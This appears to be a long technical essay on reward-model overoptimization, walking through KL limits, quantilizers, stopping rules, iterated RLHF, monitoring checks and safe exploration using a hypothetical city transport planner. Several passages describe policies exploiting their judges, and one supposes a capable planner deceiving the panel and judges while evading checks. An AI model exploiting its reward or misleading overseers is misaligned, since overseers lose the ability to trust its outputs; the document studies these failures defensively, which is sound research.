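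*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language-model judges that choose the better of two stories, either after reasoning or directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. Staff therefore can't work out a safe limit from test accuracy alone and have to run trial optimizations.

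In the same experiments, the loosest of five values of β between 0.002 and 0.1 gave the highest gold rating. If the rating never declines in a series of trials to set the limit, the series shows only that the limit could have been looser. Planner size can also matter. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 320 training steps and an 8-billion-parameter policy after about 130, so a city that upgrades its planner shouldn't keep the old stopping time.

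### Why a gold model is a weak substitute for people

A gold model makes its own mistakes. The one that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had checked it on stories written by optimized policies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its gold peak had the same opening line. The researchers also had a larger model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the policy trained with a direct judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. So the gold model's ranking may partly reflect its own biases.

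The problem gets worse with radically new outcomes. A gold model trained on ordinary comparisons has to extrapolate, just as the proxy does, when it scores a plan to replace every bus with free minibuses. If both models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, the gold score keeps rising while the plans get worse for residents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Residents may also not know what they think of a city without scheduled buses until they have lived in one, while a gold model returns a score immediately.

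These experiments are therefore good evidence that true value can rise and then fall, and they are useful for comparing methods, but we can't rely on them to locate the peak for plans that no one has tried.

### Choosing the number

The value of β is hard to interpret on its own because the optimized policy depends on the ratio U/β. If staff double the judge's scale, they have to double β to get the same planner. A KL budget is easier to interpret. Staff could train several planners with different budgets and have the panel rate 200 drafts from each. If ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two planners' averages has a standard error of 8 × √(2/200), or 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. If the ratings show no detectable difference between two budgets, the city should use the stricter one.

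For a quantilizer, staff can choose q based on the rate of serious misjudgments they would accept. The 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on that rate for ordinary drafts, so a target of 1% per proposal allows q = 0.1. Staff would need more tests to meet a target of 1% for a whole year with 50 proposals. No q would be large enough now, since even 50 unoptimized drafts have a combined bound of about 5%.

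To set the pessimism weight λ, staff can take rated plans that were not used to train the judge and divide each plan's overrating by its estimated uncertainty. If the result exceeds 2.5 for only 1% of plans, then λ = 2.5 gives a lower bound that holds for the other 99%. Staff should use high-scoring plans for this, because the search will choose plans like those. Coste and colleagues applied their weight to the variance instead and got their best results at 0.5, but they found that many reasonable values worked.

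*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the density ratio between a new policy and a safe initial one, and guarantees that risk stays under control. The proof assumes that the initial policy already meets the risk target, then extends the guarantee from each round of improvement to the next. A city without a tested reference policy therefore couldn't use this method.

### Early stopping with a guarantee

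*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a stopping rule that needs no new ratings during training. The paper treats each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. This measure is the share of time the policy spends in each combination of situation and action. Each reward function then has a direction in which average reward rises fastest, and θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically.

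An optimizer starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, this raises true reward too. Eventually the optimizer reaches a boundary, for example because it already takes a certain action every time, and has to turn and move along that boundary. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises more slowly per unit of distance.

Suppose the path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction might be another θ away, so true reward is sure to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°. Since the proxy's rate of increase is proportional to cos φ, this condition is the same as

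current rate / fastest possible rate > sin θ.

With θ = 30°, training should stop when the proxy reward is rising at half its fastest possible rate. With θ = 10°, it can continue until the rate falls to about 17% of the maximum.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on each side. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule, this never happened, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops optimization as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

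If θ is set too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to learn the reward, or from expensive expert judgments. However, θ depends on the judge's errors across every situation and action, including those that never occur in ordinary plans. The staff therefore can't get an upper bound on θ from their 3,000 tests, and the city would have to assume that the judge's errors on unfamiliar plans are limited.

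### When a penalty fails during continued training

Overoptimization can happen even if every training score is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers, using the *DAPO* recipe, which has no KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell. The model had learned habits that worked only on the training problems.

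The researchers went back to the best version of the model, made it the reference policy and continued training with different penalties:

| β | Accuracy on the separate problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly, then collapsed |
| 1.0 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

Two common ways of estimating the KL divergence gave the same pattern. When the researchers used the original, weaker model as the reference instead, accuracy fell rapidly.

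Their explanation is that the usual KL penalty works in only one direction. It penalizes a policy for writing things that the reference seldom writes, but hardly at all for abandoning things that the reference often writes. Suppose the city's reference policy proposes bus lanes half the time and better timetables the other half, while the optimized planner proposes bus lanes 99.9% of the time. The usual divergence is only 0.69 nats. The *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's plans instead, is 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the planner's share of timetable proposals approaches zero. In the experiment, raising β reduced the usual divergence sharply but the forward one much more slowly. At β = 1.0, the penalty stopped the collapse but also suppressed useful changes.

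The repair in *ARMOR* adds a correct answer from the reference policy to each group of answers used in training, and optimizes a mixture of the current policy and the reference. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. The researchers used one of those sets to choose which version to report, so its result may be inflated, but accuracy also rose on the other two. The city has no answer key, but it could add ordinary plans the panel has approved to the planner's training.

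### A monitoring routine

Staff can't be sure in advance that a setting is right, so they should run four checks at regular intervals during training and decide beforehand what result would make them stop.

| Check | Sign that the limit is too loose |
|---|---|
| The panel rates a random sample of the planner's current drafts | The judge's average score rises while the panel's average rating stalls or falls |
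| A second judge, kept out of the optimization, scores the same drafts | Its scores stop rising along with the first judge's |
| Staff record the log density ratio of each whole plan, and the average per step | The total climbs while the average per step looks small, or a few plans have enormous ratios |
| Staff search the highest-scoring plans for errors | The top plans share a trick or an omission, or the panel rates them below middling ones |

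The panel has to rate current drafts, because the planner may no longer write plans like those in the original 3,000 tests. The raters also shouldn't see the judge's scores. A sample of 200 drafts is large enough to reveal a fall in average quality but can easily miss rare, serious misjudgments. Even if all 200 are fine, up to 1.5% of drafts could still be misjudged this badly.

The second judge should come from a different model family and be trained on different data, so that it shares fewer of the first judge's errors. Staff must also avoid basing their own decisions on its scores. If they train 20 planners and keep the one that the second judge scores highest, they have run best-of-20 selection against that judge, and its scores are no longer independent evidence.

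Staff need the total distance from the reference policy over a whole proposal, as Cohen and colleagues advise, because a shift of only 0.01 nats per word adds up to 15 nats over 1,500 words. They should also compare the mix of topics with the reference policy's, because the usual KL divergence rises little when one kind of plan disappears.

Another warning sign is that the judge's internal representation of an answer is unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that answers that exploited its reward model consistently had internal representations far from those of ordinary answers. GPT-4 identified the exploits by looking for common patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of exploit.

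Reading the highest-scoring drafts finds errors that random samples miss. In the three-plan city, the unoptimized planner proposes closing the bridge once in 1,000 drafts, so a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a closure. But among 10,000 drafts, about ten would propose a closure, and those would have the highest scores. Staff could find the error in a few minutes of reading, before any optimization. They could also train a second planner with a much looser limit and read its plans, without ever carrying them out, to learn which errors the real planner would reach next.

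If a check shows a problem, staff should stop training and return to the last version that passed. They can then correct the judge with ratings of the plans it scored too highly. Tightening the limit alone leaves the error in the judge's scores.

### When every check stays quiet

All four checks can miss a harm that the panel doesn't recognize, such as the traffic that the parking charge pushes into a neighboring town. Even people who search the top plans will miss it unless they think to ask about the neighbors. The checks can also miss harms that take ten years to appear.

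A disastrous plan can go unnoticed if it is rare and its score is good but not outstanding. Suppose one draft in 100,000 has a fatal flaw and ranks in the middle. That draft will probably never appear in a sample of 200 or among the top plans, and it adds almost nothing to the average distance. Staff would catch it only if they checked every plan before carrying it out.

Familiar plans can also add up to harm over time. If the planner proposes one bridge repair a week, each proposal may be well inside the limit even though the repairs together cut off the hospital. To notice this, staff would have to measure distance for the whole series.

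Finally, a capable planner might write plans that mislead the panel as well as the judges. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because in 2022 the models weren't powerful enough. They warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. If a proposal is persuasive enough to win over residents, both judges, and the staff who read it, its ratings will look the same as a good plan's until the city carries it out.

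## Extending the checked region step by step

Every limit described so far holds the planner near plans that staff have already checked. Staff can also check more plans, which lets the planner go further under an equally strict limit. They would repeat a cycle:

1. Optimize the planner a little against the judge.
2. Draw a random sample of the planner's new drafts.
3. Have the panel rate them.
4. Retrain the judge on some of the ratings and test it on the rest.
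5. If the judge passes, make the new planner the reference policy and start again.

The test has to come after the retraining, because retraining can cause errors on plans the judge used to score correctly. If the judge fails, staff keep the current reference policy, add the misjudged plans to the training data, retrain the judge, and test it again on a new sample. Each retry gives a bad judge another chance to pass by luck, so staff should decide in advance how many retries to allow.

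### Ten doublings

Suppose each step can at most double any plan's probability. Staff can enforce this by quantilizing with q = 0.5 or by taking the better of two drafts. After ten steps, a plan can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the original reference policy. The original 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of ordinary drafts that the judge seriously misjudges. Multiplied by 1,024, that bound exceeds 100%, so the original tests no longer provide any guarantee.

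Now suppose that before each step, the panel rates 3,000 new drafts from the current planner and finds no serious misjudgment. All ten bounds have to hold at once, so staff need more than 95% confidence in each. If each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. The bound p then satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005, so p ≈ ln(200)/3,000 ≈ 0.18%.

The next step can at most double this, to about 0.35%. The same bound holds after every step. The ten tests require 30,000 ratings, plus any that staff use for retraining.

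The number of steps affects the cost. The table shows how many clean ratings staff need for the same 0.35% bound and the same overall confidence, if the total change is always 1,024-fold:

| Steps | Largest increase per step | Ratings per step | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 870,000 | 870,000 |
| 2 | 32-fold | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 5 | 4-fold | 5,200 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 2-fold | 3,000 | 30,000 |
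| 20 | 1.4-fold | 2,400 | 48,000 |

One big jump is hopelessly expensive, but very small steps also waste ratings, because every test needs enough drafts to be informative by itself.

Small steps also help staff find rare errors. Suppose the judge overrates a plan that the original planner writes once in a million drafts, and each step doubles its probability. The original test has only a 0.3% chance of including that plan. Over the ten tests, the plan appears about three times on average, so staff have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the last test, it still makes up only about one draft in 2,000.

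However, a judge has to be extremely accurate to pass. It would have an even chance of getting through ten tests in a row without a serious misjudgment only if it seriously misjudged about one draft in 43,000. Staff could instead accept up to three serious misjudgments per test, which would raise the bound after each step from 0.35% to about 0.73%.

### Four rounds with a simulated panel

Developers of language models call this kind of cycle *iterated RLHF*, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair, in place of human judges. The researchers then trained a reward model with 70 or 160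 million parameters on these choices and optimized the policy against it. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference between the small models |
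| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved more than about 200 nats from the original policy. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive gold score even at that distance. Pooling the data from all rounds gives the reward model up to four times as many examples, which probably explains part of its advantage. But training on only the newest data also worked much better than the first round, with the same number of examples. So collecting ratings on the current policy's outputs helps even when the number of ratings stays the same.

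The starting policy mattered because some damage was hard to undo. When each round continued from the latest policy, overoptimization in the second round kept the average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth, despite new data. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point produced steady improvement but didn't repair the worst runs.

The gains shrank after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model. In later rounds the average scores were closer, but the distributions still diverged again as the policy moved far from the original.

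These experiments don't test the cautious cycle, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001 and the policies could move hundreds of nats in one round. The gold model was also easier to work with than a panel, because its preferences never changed and were correct by definition. Still, based on this study, city staff should keep every old rating and go back to an earlier planner if the latest one has started to exploit the judge.

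They could restart from the original planner each time, using the improved judge and a looser limit, but they should still compare each new planner with the last one they tested. Two planners that start from the same place can write very different plans, and the doubling rule only helps if it applies to the planner whose drafts the panel rated.

### Moving the reference without new ratings

Step 5 of the cycle is a reference reset. By itself, a reset only loosens the limit, because k full rounds of training at a penalty strength of β give the same policy as one round at β/k. It provides no new information about the judge. Quantilization works the same way. The best half of the best half is the best quarter, so ten rounds at q = 0.5 amount to one round at q = 1/1,024. After ten such rounds with an uncorrected judge, a planner in the three-plan city would propose closing the bridge every time.

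In practice, though, resets have sometimes done better than this equivalence suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared them with a fixed reference on summaries of Reddit posts. The figures are how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
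|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, two setups that should match after five rounds. At about that point, the two policies scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the policy with resets had a much higher gold score.

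The equivalence describes only where training would end if it ran to completion, so the path training takes can still matter. In each round, the researchers kept training after the reward had stopped rising. The policy then settled into a *flat* region, where small changes to the policy hardly change its reward. If similar answers have similar true values, a narrow spike in the score is probably an error, and a policy in a flat region is less likely to rely on one. Consistent with this, the reward model's predictions about the policy's current answers improved late in each round.

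The advantage of resets over an ordinary KL penalty didn't carry over reliably to a second task, where the smaller language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, while the KL penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. The researchers also warn that a judge's scores can be wrong even in a flat region. If a judge overrates every car ban by 30 points, however the planner words it, the error produces no spike.

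Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, got their worst results when each round continued from the latest policy, probably because that policy had often already overoptimized when it became the new reference. This happened with a penalty of 0.0001, whereas the penalties in the reset experiments on summaries were at least 0.2. The two studies scaled their rewards differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that staff should check a planner before adopting it as the reference. Huang and colleagues did something similar in *ARMOR* when they made the best version of their model the new reference. They mixed only its correct answers into training, because adding incorrect ones made training less stable.

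### Growing a set of plans known to be safe

The panel can rate a draft without anyone carrying it out, so a terrible draft does no harm. But the city can learn the value of some plans only by trying them, and those trials have to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this problem called *SafeOpt*. SafeOpt starts from a *seed* of options known to be safe and uses the results of its trials to certify new ones.

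SafeOpt assumes that similar options have similar values. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two options, their values may differ by at most L × d(x, x′), where L is the *Lipschitz constant*. An untried option x′ joins the certified set if some certified option x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a lower confidence bound on the value of x and h is the lowest acceptable value. The algorithm then looks at two groups of certified options, those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the set. It tries whichever option in either group is most uncertain. This continues until it has found nearly the best option it can reach safely.

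For example, moving x percent of road space from cars to buses had a true value of x − x²/50 points. The value is highest at 25 percent, and above 50 percent the plan is worse than doing nothing. Up to 50 percent, each percentage point changes the value by at most 1 point, so let L = 1 and h = 0, and suppose each trial reveals the true value exactly. The city has already tried 5 percent, which is worth 4.5 points, so it can safely go up to 9.5 percent. Moving 9.5 percent is worth 7.7 points, so trying it extends the safe range to 17.2 percent. A trial at 17.2 percent extends the range to 28.5 percent, which includes the best plan. Further trials never extend it past 50 percent.

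Staff don't know L, and a more cautious guess slows the search. With L = 3, the city would need eight extensions instead of three to reach the best plan. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails. Suppose that once x passes 20 percent, ambulances get stuck in traffic and the plan's value drops by 60 points. The trials at 9.5 and 17.2 percent would not reveal this. SafeOpt would certify everything up to 28.5 percent, and the city might discover the problem only when a plan it tried delayed ambulances.

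L would have to be at least 600 to allow for a drop of 60 points within a tenth of a percentage point. The city could then extend the range from 5 percent by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes more generally that the worst-case Lipschitz constant is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding.

People's values have drops like this too. Residents may welcome a scheme that asks for volunteers but be furious about the same scheme with the word "compulsory" in it, even though an embedding could place the two texts close together. For the smoothness assumption to hold, staff would need a distance measure that puts plans far apart whenever people care about the difference. Building one takes much of the same knowledge of people's values that the judge was supposed to provide.

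SafeOpt has problems even in engineering, where distances are easier to define. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of set its confidence margins by rules of thumb, which void the safety guarantee. The proper margins require a limit on how complicated the unknown function is, which engineers can seldom work out from what they know. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant whose safety doesn't depend on that limit, though it still needs a known Lipschitz constant L. The method in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also starts from a safe seed and relies on Lipschitz continuity.

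### When people can't judge the next step

The cycle depends on people being able to judge the plans at each new step, and in several situations they can't, or can't do it in time.

Extending the region step by step is difficult when results take years to appear. A parking charge, for example, might slowly drive shops out of the city center. If staff wait five years to see the results of each step, ten steps take fifty years. If they don't wait, the panel has to rate a forecast, and a search for high ratings will tend to find plans with overoptimistic forecasts. Staff can test how well the panel predicts results by having it rate plans from twenty years ago without knowing how they turned out, but this estimates the panel's errors only for familiar kinds of plan. Early signs, such as shop closures in the first six months, give faster feedback. But once the planner is rewarded for these signs,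 they become another proxy score, and the planner may find plans that merely postpone the closures.

A slow decline is also hard to see from one step to the next. With 200 ratings of each planner, staff can detect a difference of about 2 points, so a loss of 1 point per step will usually go unnoticed, even though ten such steps add up to 10 points. Staff can catch this with little extra effort by including some of the original planner's drafts in every batch, without telling the panel which they are, and comparing each new planner with the first one as well as the previous one.

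Irreversible steps, such as demolishing a bridge, are harder to handle. SafeOpt's theory doesn't cover them because it assumes that trying one option doesn't affect the outcome of the next. Sui and colleagues mention earlier work on systems that take only actions they can recover from, but note that such safe policies don't always exist. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to situations that the system can both reach and return from. For the city, that means testing a bus lane with paint and cones before rebuilding the road.

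This is good advice, but it's easy to overestimate how reversible a plan is. The council can vote to restore its old bus routes after a year of minibuses, but by then the drivers may have found other jobs and many passengers may have bought cars.

### Good plans on the far side of bad ones

Suppose a citywide minibus service would be excellent, but a half-finished one would be worse than the present buses because passengers could no longer make connections. If the city insists that every step be at least as good as doing nothing, it can never complete the citywide service. Sui and colleagues accept this limit. Their algorithm aims for the best option it can reach through safe ones, since no method with the same information could certify any other option as safe.

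The limit applies only when staff have to carry out each step to learn its value. In the cycle of doublings, a step makes the complete minibus plan more common among the drafts, without requiring a half-finished version first. The panel can rate the complete plan as soon as a draft of it appears in a sample. Staff can also ask a city that already has minibuses, or try a full service in one isolated district. Each of these methods replaces direct experience with other evidence, and works only if that evidence is good. A panel with no experience of minibuses may badly misjudge the plan, and a district of 5,000 people may not have the traffic problems of a whole city.

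### Judges whose values change along the way

Residents who have lived with fewer cars for ten years may value quiet streets more than they did at the start. They might have learned something, or they might have got used to what the planner gave them. The cycle doesn't show which happened, because each round retrains the judge to agree with the current panel. If every step shifts the panel's values a little, the judge can pass all ten tests even if the original residents would have hated the final plan.

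Staff can at least measure the change by having today's panel rate the same 100 plans that the first panel rated. If the ratings have changed, they can ask residents why, or compare residents with people from a similar city that didn't adopt the plans. They also need to be able to withdraw approval from plans that passed years ago. SafeOpt can't do this, because it assumes values are fixed and never shrinks its certified set.

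Extending the checked region step by step does not settle whose ratings should count. People will trust the later panel if they think it is better informed, but prefer the earlier one if they think the planner's plans shaped the later panel's judgment. The same question arises for a judge that predicts what people would approve of on reflection, because its predictions depend on which experiences count as reflection and which as conditioning.

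### Extending values when the old concepts break

Sometimes the panel struggles because the concepts behind its ratings no longer fit. When buses run on fixed routes, "good service" means frequent buses, and everyone knows how to rate it. On-demand minibuses have no timetable, so "good service" could mean short waits, reliable arrival or the freedom to travel without booking, which used to go together but now may not. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, where features that made sense in one model of the world break down in another.

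In the primer *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong (2023), argue that AI alignment requires a way to extend concepts safely from the context that defined them to a more general one. They call this *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value. The approach focuses on moving from one imperfect model to the next. This is attractive for the city because staff need only notice that "good service" has split and decide what it should mean for minibuses, without a theory of good transport for every conceivable world.

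Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how to extend our values, to decide how to extend them. They include preferences for consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual, conservatism and analogy with other values. In episode *18* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong says that there is sometimes one clear extrapolation and sometimes several possible ones. When several remain, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a conservative mix of them.

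It isn't obvious how conservative the mix should be. Suppose minibuses are worth 30 points if "good service" means short waits and −20 if it means traveling without booking. The average is 5, so the city would adopt them. If the city goes by the lower figure, it rejects them, and with enough readings of "good service" it would reject nearly everything new. Meta-preferences can also be read in different ways. Conservatism favors keeping what the city has, but doesn't determine whether that means the routes, the fares or the number of people who can get to work.

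The proposal is most useful to the city for deciding when to consult the panel. If the judge's score for a plan depends heavily on which reading it uses, staff can ask the panel which reading is right and treat the plan as unchecked until the panel answers. Staff first have to notice that the readings disagree, and no known warning sign catches every case. It also helps to find out why they disagree, because more ratings will settle the matter if residents already have a view that nobody has asked for, but will only record guesses if residents have not yet formed one.

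Armstrong wants an AI to go further than the step-by-step cycle, checking its extensions of people's values with them at first and then continuing by itself once they can no longer guide it. Beyond that point, no panel's ratings could show that the AI has extended those values wrongly. A defender of value extrapolation can reply that stopping there is also a choice, and that an AI with a long record of extensions that people endorsed has earned some trust. But that record covers only steps people could judge, so using it to predict the steps they can't judge is another extrapolation from the checked region.

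## What is lost by staying with familiar plans

A cap on the density ratio restricts good and bad plans equally. Suppose the reference policy proposes a particular disastrous plan once in a million drafts, and a particular breakthrough just as rarely. If no plan can become more than 1,000 times likelier, the optimized planner will propose each in at most one draft in 1,000, even if the judge scores the breakthrough correctly. At 50 proposals a year, the city would wait at least 20 years on average for the breakthrough. MIRI also expects systems that settle for good strategies to find fewer extraordinary ones, which reduces both the benefits and the risks.

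A disastrous plan does harm only if the city carries it out, and a breakthrough needs to appear in only one draft for people to notice it. If staff read 10,000 drafts from this planner, they might find ten disasters and ten breakthroughs. If they can tell which are which, they lose little to the cap beyond the time spent reading. Otherwise, they have to accept both kinds or reject both.

Staff could also apply the limit selectively. According to MIRI, Taylor suggested requiring a quantilizer to have little impact in a particular domain rather than everywhere. The city might let its planner propose radical timetables but keep it close to the reference policy on anything that affects bridges. This preserves more good plans, but staff have to know in advance which domains could produce disasters.

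A cap also doesn't limit how much rarer a plan can become. Suppose one ordinary draft in 10,000 funds a small laboratory that later prevents an epidemic. The benefit is worth a million points, but the judge can't foresee it and gives the draft a mediocre score. Such drafts add 100 points to the average value of the reference policy's proposals, and a quantilizer that keeps only the best-scoring tenth loses all 100. This is why Carey's guarantee for quantilizers requires a ceiling on hidden benefits.

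### Act, test or refrain

Suppose a new plan would gain the city 100 points if it is good and cost it 1,000 points if it is bad, while a familiar plan is worth 0. If p is the chance that the new plan is good, then carrying it out immediately is worth an average of

100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000.

This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

Suppose staff can run a safe test that always gives the right answer but subtracts 5 points. The city carries out the new plan if it passes and uses the familiar one if it fails, so testing is worth 100p − 5. That beats the familiar plan when p is above 5%. It beats acting immediately when p is below 99.5%, because 100p − 5 is then greater than 1,100p − 1,000.

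| Chance that the plan is good | Act now | Test first | Familiar plan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −967 | −2 | 0 | Refrain |
| 50% | −450 | 45 | 0 | Test |
| 90% | −10 | 85 | 0 | Test |
| 95% | 45 | 90 | 0 | Test |
| 99.8% | 97.8 | 94.8 | 0 | Act |

At 90%, a city without a test is right to refuse the plan, but the missing test costs it 85 points.

The thresholds move when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

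| Change | Acting beats the familiar plan above | Testing beats the familiar plan above | Testing beats acting below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 5% | 99.5% |
| The test passes 1% of bad plans | 90.9% | 13.6% | 99.5% |
| The test passes 10% of bad plans | 90.9% | 52.5% | 99.4% |
| The test rejects 20% of good plans | 90.9% | 6.3% | 97.5% |
| Testing a bad plan does 50 points of harm | 90.9% | 36.7% | 99.5% |
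| Waiting for the result halves the gain | 90.9% | 10% | 94.8% |
| The familiar plan is worth −200 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 99.4% |
| A good plan gains 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.05% | 99.5% |
| A bad plan costs a million | 99.99% | 5% | 99.9995% |

Passing bad plans is a much more serious fault in a test than rejecting good ones. If the test passes 10% of bad plans, each bad plan that staff test loses an average of 100 points, as much as a good plan gains. If a bad plan could lose a million points, even a test that passes just 1% of bad plans is worth running only if the plan is already at least 99.1% likely to be good. Staff may also underestimate this failure rate if they measure it on ordinary plans.

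A good, cheap test also means that staff need only a rough idea of p, because testing is the right choice at both 10% and 90%. Without a test, they have to know whether p is above 91%, and a judge's confidence in an unfamiliar plan is poor evidence of that. If the judge puts p at 95% and it is really 80%, the city loses an average of 120 points by acting.

Sometimes a test in one district also settles the question for others. If it does so for nine others, a good plan gains 1,000 points in total, and testing is worthwhile when the plan has more than a 0.5% chance of being good. This strengthens the case for extending the checked region in steps. But if the opportunity disappears while staff are testing, the test is worthless, and the city has to decide whether to act without it.

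### How much lies beyond the reference policy?

Nobody has measured how many excellent policy proposals a language model would rarely or never write. Researchers have measured something similar in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

This number also shows what a cap on the density ratio costs. It is the accuracy of best-of-k sampling with a perfect checker, which caps the density ratio at k. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report the figures for two pretrained models on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

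| Cap on the density ratio | Accuracy with 4 billion parameters | Accuracy with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 27.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 68.3% |

With a perfect checker, loosening the cap keeps adding solutions, with no sign of the gains stopping at 256. A strict cap would therefore miss many solutions here. Some of the later gains are probably luck, though, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

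Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On this evidence, training made correct answers more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning and lost some rare solutions.

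Yue and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. A distance penalty therefore may not preserve the reference policy's rare good answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. It finds that trained models do better at every number of attempts when the reasoning must also be correct. Lucky guesses are a real problem, but they may not fully explain Yue and colleagues' result. They read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that an original model had rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

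The newest results suggest that both sides are partly right. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%, but the trained and original models performed equally well with 256 attempts. The researchers then built a hybrid that used the trained model's choice at the positions where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the total, and sampled from the original model everywhere else. The hybrid solved 19.0% of problems with one attempt and 67.5% with 256.

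The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the original could be due to chance. The result suggests that a model can become more reliable without losing as much variety as it does in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid found reasoning paths the original model lacked.

In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. The report concludes that training first brings out dormant abilities and then makes the model use them more consistently. It considers pretraining knowledge a rigid upper bound.

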